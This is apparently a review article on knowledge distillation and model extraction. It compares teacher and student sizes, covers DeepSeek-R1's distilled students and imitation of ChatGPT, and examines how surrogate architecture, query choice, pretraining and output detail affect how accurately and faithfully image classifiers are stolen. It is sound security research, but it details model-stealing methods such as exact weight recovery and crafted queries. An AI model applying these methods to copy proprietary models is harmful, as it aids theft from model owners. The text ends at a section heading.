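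Eight out of eleven tasks is a high count for a paper that plays down the capacity gap, but the individual results are noisy. Most tasks had 100 test questions, so a single score can easily be off by five points, and most combinations had only one training run. If two teachers were equally good, the smaller one would still lead by chance at the smallest student size on about half the tasks. Its lead was 8 points or less in five of the eight cases, but between 15 and 26 points in the other three, which is harder to attribute to noise. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no reliable capacity gap, but none of the four was among the eight that had shown one for teacher size.

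The benefit of a much stronger teacher usually outweighed any such effect. On the bracket-closing task, the 72-billion-parameter teacher was right 61% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter teacher was right 32% of the time. Their 1.5-billion-parameter students averaged 50% and 13%, respectively, over three runs. The stronger teacher had also solved 90 of the 150 training problems, compared with 49 for the weaker one, so its student had nearly twice as many examples.

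To separate the number of examples from their quality, Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment using only problems that both teachers had solved. On bracket closing, the average difference between the two teachers' students fell from 18.5 points to 3.3. Over all 15 tasks and four student sizes, the filter lowered the students' average from 68.0% to 64.3% with the large teacher and from 67.5% to 65.7% with the small one, so the small teacher now looked better. Most of the large teacher's advantage came from solving more of the training problems, and Li and colleagues' filter had removed it.

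Li and colleagues used the same problems for both teachers in a pair, so they could test whether one teacher's solutions were harder to learn from than the other's. That is the right way to isolate a capacity gap, but it can mislead someone choosing a teacher, who has no reason to discard correct solutions. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested that practical choice, but their results don't separate the effect of the solutions' quality from the effect of their number.

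Their comparison of short and long solutions is also a weak test of Li and colleagues' strongest result, because the puzzles needed little writing. The 0.5-billion-parameter students wrote about 300 tokens per answer after training on short solutions and 450 after training on long ones. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the long answers ran to thousands of tokens. A small student may handle answers of a few hundred tokens but still fail at answers that long.

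Distillation could also lower performance on puzzles that fell just below the 30-point threshold. On an object-counting task, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 82% before distillation to between 40% and 56% afterwards, depending on the teacher. On an arithmetic task, the 0.5-billion-parameter student's score rose from 27% to 89% with the 72-billion-parameter teacher but only to 58% with the 14-billion-parameter one. The larger teacher produced the better student here, which is the opposite of a capacity gap.

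### How the shortfall changes with the student's size

The students of DeepSeek-R1 show how the loss changes with their size when one strong teacher supplies a lot of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training the teacher by reinforcement learning and then fine-tuning smaller public models on about 800,000 samples. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists the scores of the Qwen students. The last column of the table below adds a 2026 series of students that Kajitsuka and colleagues trained on QwQ-32B-Preview's solutions. The figures in brackets are shortfalls in percentage points.

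| Student's size | DeepSeek-R1's students, AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1's students, MATH-500 | QwQ's students, 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | – | – | 48.7% (39.4) |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% (50.9) | 83.9% (13.4) | 68.5% (19.6) |
| 3 billion | – | – | 76.1% (12.0) |
| 7 billion | 55.5% (24.3) | 92.8% (4.5) | 82.9% (5.2) |
| 14 billion | 69.7% (10.1) | 93.9% (3.4) | – |
| 32 billion | 72.6% (7.2) | 94.3% (3.0) | – |
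| Teacher itself | 79.8% | 97.3% | 88.1% |

In all three columns, larger copies have a smaller shortfall, but the shortfall also depends heavily on the test. The 1.5-billion-parameter copy's shortfall is nearly four times as large on AIME, a competition for strong school students, as on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A copy can therefore score close to its teacher on an easier test and still be far behind on a hard one.

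AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so scores on it are rough. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested the two smallest DeepSeek students and got 28.7% (±4.8 points) and 52.3% (±6.3 points). In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored higher on AIME than the 7-billion one (40.0% against 36.7%), but the larger student was ahead on MATH, which has many more problems.

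All of these students gained from distillation, despite the shortfall. The two smallest are most fairly compared with Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models of the same sizes, which the Qwen developers trained to solve mathematics problems. In the repeat tests, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 15.7% on AIME 2024 and 82.9% on MATH-500, while DeepSeek's student scored 52.3% and 94.1%. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the model its 32-billion-parameter student started from. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the student scored 72.6%.

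Small networks can perform better than they do after distillation alone. Other developers trained the distilled DeepSeek students further by reinforcement learning, and their scores on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 43.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 55.5% to 69.8% at 7 billion, and from 72.6% to 79.7% (almost exactly the teacher's score) at 32 billion. The networks did not get larger, so they could already represent better solutions than distillation had found. But the extra training concentrated on tasks with checkable answers, so it does not show that the students could match the teacher on everything else.

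Smaller students also seem to need more text. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models fine-tuned on s1K, a curated set of 1,000 worked solutions. On MATH, the s1K model trailed DeepSeek's student by 39 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 11 at 14 billion, and 4 at 32 billion. But the two groups started from different versions of Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek's smallest students had the advantage of versions specialised in mathematics.

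*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) avoids the problem of earlier training by starting every student from random weights. Its teacher is a search algorithm rather than a neural network, and the training text records the steps the algorithm takes to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Twelve students, with 0.1 million to 5.65 million parameters, learned from the same records. The accuracy gap between student and algorithm shrank steadily as student size increased, from 65 points to 13. These networks are tiny, but only their size varies, so the experiment links the loss to size more directly than comparisons of ready-made language models do.

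### Copying style without ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small public models could acquire most of ChatGPT's abilities by training on its text, as many developers then believed. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and were trained on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet it was no more accurate on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general problem-solving than before the training, and sometimes less accurate.

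The imitation models had learned to write confident, well-organised answers in ChatGPT's style. In one example, an imitation model and ChatGPT both explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation was wrong throughout. The raters often missed such errors. Training on more conversations did not fix the problem, but starting with a larger model steadily improved results. Gudibande and colleagues argue that the starting model's knowledge comes from its original training, which used about a thousand times as much text as the imitation did.

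Copying ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers modelled on a single test of factual knowledge, the imitation model scored well above the starting model on that test and approached ChatGPT's accuracy.

Results from later reasoning models weakened the general conclusion that text transfers style and little else. DeepSeek's student models improved by tens of points on problems with checkable answers, which a change of style could not achieve. The students' training text was closer to Gudibande and colleagues' narrow dataset than to the mixed conversations those researchers also used, since much of it was worked solutions to the kinds of problem on the tests. It also showed the steps leading to an answer, which a short factual reply does not.

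Small students, and students trained to copy a teacher across many tasks, may still learn its style without gaining its ability. Li and colleagues found that the tokens that changed most after training on a strong teacher's solutions were mainly words such as "wait", "but" and "let". A student can learn the phrases a teacher uses to check its work without getting any better at finding mistakes.

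## Does the loss also appear in model extraction attacks?

Model extraction can cause the same loss, because a small network's capacity is limited whether an attacker or a distiller trains it on a large network's answers. But attackers don't have to use a smaller network, and many don't. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers, where the size of the attacker's copy usually changes its accuracy by a few percentage points. The choice of query images, the amount of detail in the target model's answers, and pretraining the copy on a different, larger dataset can each change accuracy by 20 points or more.

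### Which copying methods can reduce capacity

Someone who steals a network's weights gets the full-size network, with no loss of accuracy. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive data, treats this theft as a different threat from model extraction.

Exact recovery also avoids the loss, although it relies on queries. It aims for what Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input. The weights can still differ. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the outputs unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell from the outputs which version the owner has. Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one hidden layer by finding inputs at which single units switch on or off and solving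 for the weights, which required the raw logits at high numerical precision.

They also prove that some networks take too many queries to copy in practice. A designer can build a two-layer network of width $3k$ that outputs zero on all but about one in $p^k$ inputs, where $p$ is the number of values each input coordinate can take. A copier may have to try about $p^k$ inputs to find a nonzero output. For ordinary image pixels $p$ is 256, so a network of width 30 can require about $10^{24}$ queries.

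More recent work has extended exact recovery to deeper networks, but these networks are still tiny. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) recovers networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, using only the target's top answers. It finds all the units except those that never or rarely become active, and the copies agree with their targets on over 98% of random inputs. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) could not recover everything even with privileged access to the target's internal values. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 units with the Leaky ReLU activation function and none with the more common ReLU.

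Pruning, the method behind the "law of capacity gap" for language models, keeps only part of the original model's architecture and weights. It requires access to the weights, so an outsider who sees only the model's outputs cannot use it.

| Way of copying | What the copier needs | Copy's architecture | Loss from reduced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The model file | Same as the original | None |
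| Exact recovery | Answers to queries, and a small enough target | Same as the original | None |
| Pruning | The model file, and usually more training | Partly the same | Depends on how much is deleted |
| Training on outputs | Answers to queries | Any | Only if the copy has too little capacity |

Only the last method is both available to an ordinary user and practical for large networks, and it lets the outsider choose the size of the copy. Unlike a distiller, an outsider may care only about performance, not size. *DAWN* (2019), a paper on marking stolen models, concluded from earlier experiments that extraction succeeds only if the surrogate has at least as much capacity as its target. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reports that attackers still typically choose an architecture with at least as much capacity as they suspect the target has. Many extraction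 experiments therefore don't reduce capacity, so any performance loss in them must have another cause.

### A large image classifier copied into smaller networks

In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues extracted a then state-of-the-art image classifier into two much smaller surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-200. The target had 193 million parameters, and its owners had trained it on a billion Instagram images. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images for which the true class is among the five most probable answers, was 97.2%. Jagielski and colleagues queried the target with ImageNet pictures and trained the surrogates on the probabilities it returned. The networks are old designs now, but the experiment has a same-size baseline for each surrogate and tests two query budgets.

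| Surrogate | Share of ImageNet used | Same-size baseline | Surrogate | Accuracy shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% | 14.5 |
| ResNet-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% | 4.2 |
| ResNet-200 | 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% | 2.9 |

All four surrogates beat their baselines, so training on the target's answers worked better than training on the dataset's own labels. The larger surrogate was 1.3 points more accurate than the smaller one with all the images and 2.1 points with a tenth of them. Using ten times as many images added about 10 points for either architecture, far more than changing the architecture did.

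The remaining shortfalls of 4.2 and 2.9 points are not due to capacity alone, because the surrogates were trained on at most 1.3 million images and the target on a billion. The experiment included no surrogate as large as the target, so it can't show how much of the shortfall would remain at equal size. Fidelity, also measured on the top five answers, was 94.6% for the ResNet-50 and 96.2% for the ResNet-200 with all the images. The baselines scored 93.9% and 95.1% without training on the target's answers, so most of the agreement came from both networks being good at the task.

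Top-5 accuracy is also a lenient measure. The best surrogate that queried the target on only a tenth of the images also learned from the rest, by training to guess how far each picture had been rotated. Its top answer was right on 64.5% of test images, compared with 84.2% for the target. That gap is nearly 20 points, compared with 11 points when any of the top five answers counts.

### Three surrogates on the same task

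Oliynyk and colleagues compared architectures more directly. All their targets were CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only hard labels. One was SimpleNet, a convolutional network with about 5 million parameters, and the other two were ResNet-34s with about 21 million. One ResNet-34 started from random weights and the other had pretraining on ImageNet. For each target they trained a SimpleNet, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34 as surrogates. With 45,000 queries taken from CIFAR-10's own training images, the surrogates reached these accuracies:

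| Surrogate | Target: SimpleNet (91.76%) | Target: ResNet-34, no pretraining (93.61%) | Target: ResNet-34, pretrained (97.14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, no pretraining | 90.27% | 90.45% | 90.12% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 95.28% | 95.29% | 95.39% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 96.29% | 96.67% | 96.49% |

In the last column, the shortfall is 7.0 points for SimpleNet, 1.8 for ResNet-18 and 0.7 for ResNet-34. This is not clear evidence of an effect of size, because each copy's accuracy barely changes from one target to the next. SimpleNet scores about 90% whether it copies the best target or the worst, and a ResNet-34 that copies SimpleNet is 4.5 points more accurate than its target.

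The choice of query images probably explains this. The targets had trained on CIFAR-10, and networks usually classify nearly all their own training images correctly, so the labels they returned were probably close to the true labels. Each surrogate would then have learned from nearly the same data as a network trained directly on CIFAR-10. SimpleNet reached 91.76% when trained directly, slightly more than as a surrogate, which fits this explanation. Results on CINIC-10, another set of images of the same kinds of object, fit it as well. There, ResNet-18 surrogates improved with their targets, reaching 87.6%, 89.4% and 91.4%.

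Comparing rows mixes the effect of architecture with the effect of pretraining, because both ResNet surrogates were pretrained on ImageNet and SimpleNet was not. The scores of the targets, which were trained directly, give a rough idea of how much each contributes. Without pretraining, ResNet-34 scores 1.9 points higher than SimpleNet, and pretraining adds another 3.5, about two-thirds of the total difference. If the proportions were similar for surrogates, architecture would explain only about 2 of the 6.4 points between the top and bottom rows of the last column.

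The two pretrained surrogates make a fairer comparison. ResNet-18 has about half as many parameters as ResNet-34 and scored between 1.0 and 1.4 points lower. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar difference between their two surrogates on the full ImageNet, though the measures differ.

### Larger surrogates with few queries

ResNet-34's advantage depends on the query budget. These are the accuracies of the surrogates when the target was the ResNet-34 without pretraining:

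| Queries | SimpleNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.41% | 82.31% | 79.35% |
| 5,000 | 72.28% | 89.11% | 88.54% |
| 10,000 | 79.55% | 92.01% | 91.91% |
| 20,000 | 85.15% | 93.35% | 94.73% |
| 45,000 | 90.45% | 95.29% | 96.67% |

With 1,000 queries, the smaller ResNet was 3 points ahead of the larger one, even though the larger one had the same architecture as the target. The smaller ResNet was also ahead for the other two targets, by 0.5 and 1.0 points. By 20,000 queries, ResNet-34 was ahead for every target.

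The likely reason is estimation error, the loss from having too few examples. A larger network can fit 1,000 labelled images in more ways, and many of them give wrong answers on new images. As the number of examples grows, this disadvantage shrinks and the larger network's ability to represent more functions starts to help. This effect differs from the capacity gap because the original stays the same and only the copy gets larger.

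SimpleNet's deficit against ResNet-18 falls from 32 points to 5 as the query budget grows. More examples would not reduce a deficit caused by functions that SimpleNet cannot represent, so most of the initial 32 points must come from something else, probably the lack of pretraining. SimpleNet was still improving at the end, gaining 5 points between 20,000 and 45,000 queries.

An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues supports this account of small budgets. They extracted a CIFAR-10 classifier with 250 queries, and the surrogate reached 53.4% accuracy when it trained on those images alone. When it also trained on the remaining images, without querying the target about them, accuracy rose to 88.0%. Both runs used the same number of answers from the target, so the lower score is weak evidence of what the surrogate could represent.

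*Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (Zhang, Fang and Shi, 2021) reports a case on ImageNet where a larger surrogate did worse than a smaller one. The target was a ResNet-50 and the surrogates had no pretraining. With 100,000 queries, a ResNet-18 surrogate reached 23.6% accuracy and a ResNet-50 only 18.1%. The ResNet-50 reached 77.8% with a million queries, which shows that its poor first result came from a shortage of examples. The ResNet-18 was not tested with a million queries, so we don't know whether the order reversed. The paper lists the target's own accuracy as 84.5%, well above the 76% or so that a ResNet-50 normally reaches on ImageNet. This makes it uncertain how far the surrogates fell short of the target, but doesn't affect the comparison between them.

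### Matching the surrogate to the data or to the target

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should fit the surrogate's complexity to the data and pay less attention to the target's size. They argue that the owner may have chosen a far larger network than the task requires, in which case a much smaller one can copy everything that matters. They suggest judging an architecture by how well it performs on the original task when trained on the original data with true labels, which amounts to measuring the same-size baseline. Results on their other query sets partly support this advice. ResNet-34 usually beat ResNet-18 as a surrogate on CINIC-10, which appears to be harder than CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 did better on artificial images, which appear to be easier, at query budgets of 1,000 and 5,000.

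This advice is sensible for a ten-class problem on which a network with 5 million parameters already gets nearly 92% right, but it is less informative about targets whose tasks require a large network. If only very large networks do a task well, a surrogate chosen to suit the task will be about as large as one chosen to match the target, and a smaller surrogate will lose accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues did not test such a task.

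Most earlier studies recommended a surrogate at least as complex as the target, including the influential *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018). Orekondy and colleagues trained two targets, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16, to recognise the 256 kinds of object in the Caltech-256 dataset, and copied each into seven architectures using ImageNet pictures as queries. The surrogates' accuracy rose with what they call model complexity, from AlexNet at the bottom to ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 at the top. A surrogate from a different family could do as well as one from the target's own. ResNet-34, for example, copied both targets about equally well.

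But the more complex network in that ranking is not always the larger one. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters, nearly three times as many as ResNet-34, and came last because its design is older and less effective. All the surrogates began with weights pretrained on ImageNet, which covers 42% of the Caltech categories, so the ranking may largely reflect how well each network could recognise objects before it was trained on any of the target's answers. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a complex pretrained network brings more information about the features on which the target relies.

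A more complex surrogate no longer had an advantage when Orekondy and colleagues extracted a commercial service that recognises facial characteristics. A ResNet-34 and a ResNet-101 both reached between 76% and 82% of the service's performance, for about $30 worth of queries. Orekondy and colleagues infer that a compact network is enough for this task. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that pretraining helped the surrogates less because the service had probably not started from the same weights. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment cannot distinguish them because nobody outside the company knew the service's architecture or training data.

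Zhang and colleagues also looked for an ideal architecture when the surrogate has no pretraining. Their targets classified small pictures of clothing, and their queries were white noise, which contains no clothing at all. They used three architectures with roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 4 million parameters, each as both target and surrogate:

| Target | Smallest surrogate | Middle surrogate | Largest surrogate |
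|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (88.0%) | 40.9% | 28.1% | 24.1% |
| Middle (90.7%) | 23.6% | 62.6% | 25.1% |
| Largest (91.1%) | 11.5% | 15.8% | 23.7% |

They conclude that neither the most complex surrogate nor one that matches the target is always best. The first half is clearly right, but the second is harder to see in these figures, because the matching surrogate did best for every target. The exception is in the last column, where the largest surrogate copied the middle target slightly better than it copied a target with its own architecture, but an outsider can't choose the target's architecture. When noise is the only training data, a network's behavior on real pictures may depend heavily on its layout, which could explain why matching mattered so much here. It seems to matter less with more sensible queries. When the same researchers copied a Caltech-256 classifier without pretraining,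 using Caltech photographs, surrogates of three sizes all scored between 20.1% and 21.8%, and the smallest did marginally best.

Modest changes to the surrogate's architecture often make little difference to how well an attack works. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, tried surrogates that were longer, shorter, wider or thinner than the target, and four of their five methods worked about equally well with all of them. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) covers graph models, which learn from linked items such as papers that cite each other. Compact surrogates often matched the target's accuracy with far fewer parameters, but a surrogate with a more elaborate architecture, GPS, had the highest fidelity on every dataset. Size may therefore matter more to an attacker who wants the target's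 exact behaviour than to one who wants a good classifier.

### Losses that occur without a smaller surrogate

*SoK* (2026) reviews attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers. It does not rank extraction methods across papers, because studies often change the surrogate's architecture, the query strategy and the level of detail in the answers at the same time. Experiments that keep the architecture fixed better show how much the other conditions matter.

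In their main experiments, Orekondy and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-34 as both target and surrogate, so the surrogate had all the capacity it needed. They compared queries drawn from the target's own training images with 60,000 random pictures from ImageNet:

| Task | Target | Surrogate, target's training images | Surrogate, ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
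| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

With ImageNet pictures, the surrogates scored 3.4 to 10.4 points lower than targets of the same size. These shortfalls are as large as most in the earlier comparisons of small and large surrogates, so a shortfall of this size in an extraction attack isn't evidence that the surrogate lacks capacity. It is perhaps more surprising that the surrogates did so well, since ImageNet has almost none of the bird species and no retinal scans.

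The loss is much larger when the queries are chosen badly. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) extracted a CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 95.5%. When they queried it with pictures from CIFAR-100, which come from the same larger collection as those in CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 93.5%. The best result was 66.6% with photographs of house numbers and 37.2% with handwritten digits. They wrote that the surrogate needed only "sufficient capacity", and the 93.5% result shows that it had enough.

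How much the queries matter depends on the task. When Truong and colleagues instead extracted a classifier of house numbers, entirely random inputs gave the surrogate an accuracy of over 84%. They suggest that digits are simple enough for a network to learn even from meaningless pictures. They then trained a second network to generate queries on which the surrogate and target disagreed. With these, the surrogate reached 99% of the target's accuracy on house numbers after 2 million queries, but only 92% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. This fits the view of Oliynyk and colleagues that knowing the task's difficulty is more useful to an attacker than knowing the target's size.

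Pretraining had an even larger effect in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. They used 10,000 queries to copy a Caltech-256 classifier into a pretrained ResNet-34, the same architecture as the target. The surrogate scored 78.1%, against the target's 78.4%. Without pretraining, it scored 20.1%. Only the surrogate's starting weights differed, so they account for the entire 58-point drop. Much of what the pretrained surrogate appeared to have extracted from the target therefore came from its pretraining. The training procedure also mattered, as Adam, a popular method for updating a network's weights, always produced much worse surrogates than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

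Pretraining the surrogate does not always prevent the loss. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with ImageNet queries on pretrained ResNet-34s and on small networks of five or nine layers trained from scratch. The surrogates were always large pretrained networks.

| Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
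|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

Both surrogates lost between 20 and 37 points when they copied the smaller targets, the opposite of what we would expect if the surrogates lacked capacity. Atli and colleagues conclude that the attack works less well when the surrogate and target have different architectures. But a VGG-16 surrogate copied the ResNet-34 targets fairly well despite having a different architecture. The pretraining that those targets shared with the surrogates seems a better explanation.

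Oliynyk and colleagues found no such collapse. Their pretrained ResNets reached 95% to 96% when copying a SimpleNet trained from scratch. The difference probably comes from the queries, since Oliynyk's team used CIFAR-10 images and Atli's team used unrelated ones. A small network trained only on traffic signs may respond to a picture of a dog in ways that give a surrogate very little information about traffic signs, while a pretrained target at least has consistent features for dogs.

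An owner can also make copying harder by returning less detail. Atli and colleagues compared surrogates that received all the target's probabilities with surrogates that received only the top answer. All the surrogates and targets were pretrained ResNet-34s.

| Task | Target | Surrogate, all probabilities | Surrogate, top answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
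| 200 bird species | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| 43 traffic signs | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

The loss was greatest for the two tasks with 200 or more classes, where a single answer leaves out the most information. Atli and colleagues describe the loss on the other three tasks as low or zero, but on CIFAR-10 it was 17.5 points. Orekondy and colleagues found that a few probabilities are enough to recover much of the lost accuracy. On Caltech-256, a surrogate trained on only the top answer reached between 76% and 84% of the accuracy it reached when trained on all the probabilities. Training on the top two probabilities raised this to 91%, and training on the top five raised it to 96%.

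Unsuitable queries can also make the loss uneven across classes, much as distillation does. When Atli and colleagues copied the CIFAR-10 classifier with 100,000 ImageNet pictures, the surrogate was 2 points less accurate than its target on cars but 17 points less accurate on horses. The target had labelled relatively few of the queries as horses, so the surrogate had few examples of that class to train on, and giving it more capacity would not have added any.

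## What does a smaller architecture do to the copy's agreement with the original?

A smaller copy usually agrees with its original less often, mostly because it is less accurate. Two models with very different accuracies must give different answers on many inputs. But copies the same size as their originals also disagree with them, on anywhere from under 1% to more than 20% of test inputs, so a larger copy won't necessarily agree closely with its original.

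### How accuracy limits fidelity

Suppose the original has accuracy $a$ and the copy has a lower accuracy $b$. The copy is right on only a share $b$ of the inputs, so on at least $a-b$ of them the original is right and the copy is wrong, and there the two answers must differ. The same argument works with the models swapped, so fidelity $F$ satisfies

$$F\le 1-|a-b|$$

In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang and colleagues of earlier sections) state the same relation in terms of errors: the copy's error rate is at most the target's plus the share of inputs on which the two models disagree.

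Fidelity reaches this limit only if the copy never succeeds where the original fails and repeats the original's answer whenever both are wrong. Let $r$ be the share of inputs that the copy gets right and the original gets wrong, and $w$ the share on which they make different mistakes. Then

$$1-F=(a-b)+2r+w$$

The share $r$ counts twice because each input that only the copy gets right offsets one that only the original gets right when their accuracies are compared, but the two models disagree on both inputs. In the earlier example with 1,000 test images, this gives 50 + 2 × 20 + 15 = 105 disagreements.

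The table shows the bound applied to three surrogates. Oliynyk and colleagues trained them on the outputs of their pretrained ResNet-34, which had 97.14% accuracy, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 images as queries.

| Surrogate | Accuracy | Highest possible fidelity | Actual fidelity | Disagreement due to the accuracy difference | Other disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 90.12% | 92.98% | 90.33% | 7.02 | 2.65 |
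| ResNet-18 | 95.39% | 98.25% | 95.44% | 1.75 | 2.81 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.49% | 99.35% | 96.84% | 0.65 | 2.51 |

SimpleNet disagreed with the target on 9.67% of the test images, and its lower accuracy made at least 7.02 percentage points of disagreement unavoidable. The ResNet-34 surrogate, which has the same architecture as the target, disagreed on 3.16%, of which the accuracy difference explains only 0.65 points. The remaining disagreement, shown in the last column, is nearly the same for all three surrogates, so almost all the extra disagreement of the smaller ones comes from their lower accuracy. SimpleNet was also the only surrogate without pretraining, so its size is not the only reason for its lower accuracy.

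The difference in accuracy between surrogate and target explains less of their disagreement when the target is weaker. A SimpleNet surrogate agreed with a SimpleNet target on 90.61% of the images. Another SimpleNet agreed almost exactly as often with the pretrained ResNet-34, which has about four times as many parameters. The SimpleNet surrogate and SimpleNet target differed in accuracy by only 1.49 points, which leaves 7.90 points of their disagreement unexplained by accuracy.

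The bound also weakens earlier evidence about capacity. Cho and Hariharan found that a small student disagreed with its largest teacher on 7.0% of test images, compared with 6.3% for a smaller teacher, and concluded that the student could not match the largest one. But the larger teacher was about 3.6 points more accurate than its student, and the smaller teacher only about 2.4. Subtracting these differences leaves 3.4 points of disagreement with the larger teacher and 3.9 with the smaller one. The student may still have been too small to become as accurate as the larger teacher, but the disagreement figures add no separate evidence of that.

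### Why copies disagree with originals of the same size

Some of the disagreement is due to chance. Training usually begins from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. Even if both are fixed, the arithmetic on a graphics processor can vary slightly from one run to the next. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness by training surrogates on a target's answers to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with ten runs for each setting. They measured agreement on test images, images altered to mislead the target (adversarial inputs), and random noise.

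| Inputs | Same starting weights and order | Same order only | Same starting weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial inputs | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Controlling both sources of randomness raised agreement on test images by only 0.3 points. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set could not exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. That figure depends on the task and on a network that was only about 90% accurate, and copies in other experiments have reached much higher agreement. More generally, a copy can be much less faithful on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. Jagielski and colleagues found agreement easiest to achieve on images typical of their class.

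Agreement on a test set is therefore weak evidence of agreement on other kinds of input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, even for someone who has the weights of both, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They also cite a proof that some deep networks with random weights are hard to copy with methods that learn from averages over many examples, as ordinary training does. The number of examples these methods need grows exponentially with the network's depth. The proof does not directly cover trained networks, whose weights are not random.

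Poor optimisation also reduces agreement. In the experiment by Stanton and colleagues with identical ResNet-20s, described earlier, students failed to match their teachers even on the training images, and agreed with them on only about 77% of unseen CIFAR-100 images.

Stanton and colleagues made a nearly perfect copy on an easier task. They trained the teacher, a small convolutional network called LeNet-5, on only 200 handwritten digits, and it reached 84% to 86% accuracy. They then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's outputs for the 60,000 MNIST training digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough examples, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits, so it must have reproduced nearly all the teacher's mistakes.

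On harder tasks, two networks of the same size that are about equally accurate can still disagree often. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 teacher was 74.8% accurate and its ResNet-50 student 75.3%, yet they disagreed on 14.5% of the images. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a student and teacher with the same architecture disagreed on 13.5% of reviews, although their accuracies were only one percentage point apart.

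Stanton and colleagues also tested whether the students were learning from the wrong images. They split the CIFAR-100 training set in half and trained the teacher, an ensemble of ResNet-56s, on one half. A student taught with the same half was more accurate than one taught with the unseen half, but agreed with the teacher less. A student taught with both halves had both advantages, but its agreement still reached only about 85%. Unseen images reveal more of a teacher's behaviour, but in this experiment the gain in agreement was too small to make the student more accurate as well.

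In Stanton and colleagues' control, described earlier, students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement measured in these experiments therefore came from similar training data and methods rather than from learning from that particular teacher.

In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues trained a copy using the target's architecture, starting weights, training images and optimiser settings, which is more than a real attacker would have. The copy still agreed with the target on only 94.25% of test images. They argue that ordinary training is designed to solve a task well, and that there are many good solutions besides the target's.

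### Experiments that changed the copy's size

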